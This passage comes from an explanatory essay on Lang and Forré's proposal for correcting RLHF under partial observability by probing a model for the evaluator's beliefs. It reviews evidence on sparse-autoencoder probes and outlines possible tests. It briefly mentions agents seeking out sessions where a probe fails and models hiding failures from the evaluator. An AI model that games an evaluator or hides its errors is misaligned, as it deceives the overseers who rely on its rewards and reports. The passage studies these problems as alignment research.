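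The tests with changed examples are more relevant, because the proposed probe learns from observations but must score full trajectories. Kantamneni and colleagues used eight such datasets, with changes such as translating the text into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Sparse-autoencoder probes often generalised worse than the baseline on these too. The change from a short log to a complete session could be larger than any of these, and a probe that works well on average could still fail on the rare sessions that an agent learns to seek out. The two models are from 2024 and small by current standards, so more capable ones may do better.

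*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) attributes the negative results on sparse autoencoders to tasks in which researchers name a concept in advance and then try to detect or change it. It finds positive results when researchers want to discover concepts they had not thought of. Sparse autoencoders could therefore help a designer whose feature list omits something, such as the reviewer's liking for fast programs. An ordinary probe is probably better for checking whether an adapted model shares the evaluator's belief about a hidden failure, because the designer can name that concept in advance.

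There may also be no single natural list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) finds that larger sparse autoencoders may learn narrower concepts that combine others, as well as concepts that smaller ones missed. A smaller autoencoder might have one feature for failures and another for suppressed errors, while a larger one has a feature for hidden failures. This matters little for coverage if a linear translation can recover the evaluator's concepts, and a ready-made feature for a combination can even help. But each extra feature needs evidence to determine its reward.

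These results all measure how well a probe detects a concept, whereas the theorem requires an exact translation. Lang and colleagues' error bound covers mistakes in a belief matrix, but Lang and Forré list an approximate theory of covering models as future work. Until that theory exists, a 95% detection rate can't be converted into a bound on the error in the return.

### Whether anyone has tried it

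Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary and did not test it, and no later test of the full procedure seems to have appeared. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers choose, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity. Researchers could then derive definite predictions from the theory, vary how much the evaluator sees, and check whether the failures appear where expected.

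For foundation models, they suggest starting with the same model in both roles and observations that lack important information. The baseline would be naive RLHF, whose reward model receives full trajectories from the start. The installer would suit this test if the sessions were long enough to make the reading task realistic. It would also help to give the simulated evaluator a different suspicion from the model's, because matching suspicions would hide the most likely source of error.

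They also suggest fitting the probe only to cases where the stand-in models the evaluator's beliefs correctly. These should include all the easy cases, where the evaluator understood what happened, and some where the evaluator was wrong in a predictable way. This seems the most practical version of the idea, because the stand-in no longer has to imitate every mistake the evaluator makes. But someone has to identify the suitable cases, and they can't do so from the evaluator's scores alone.
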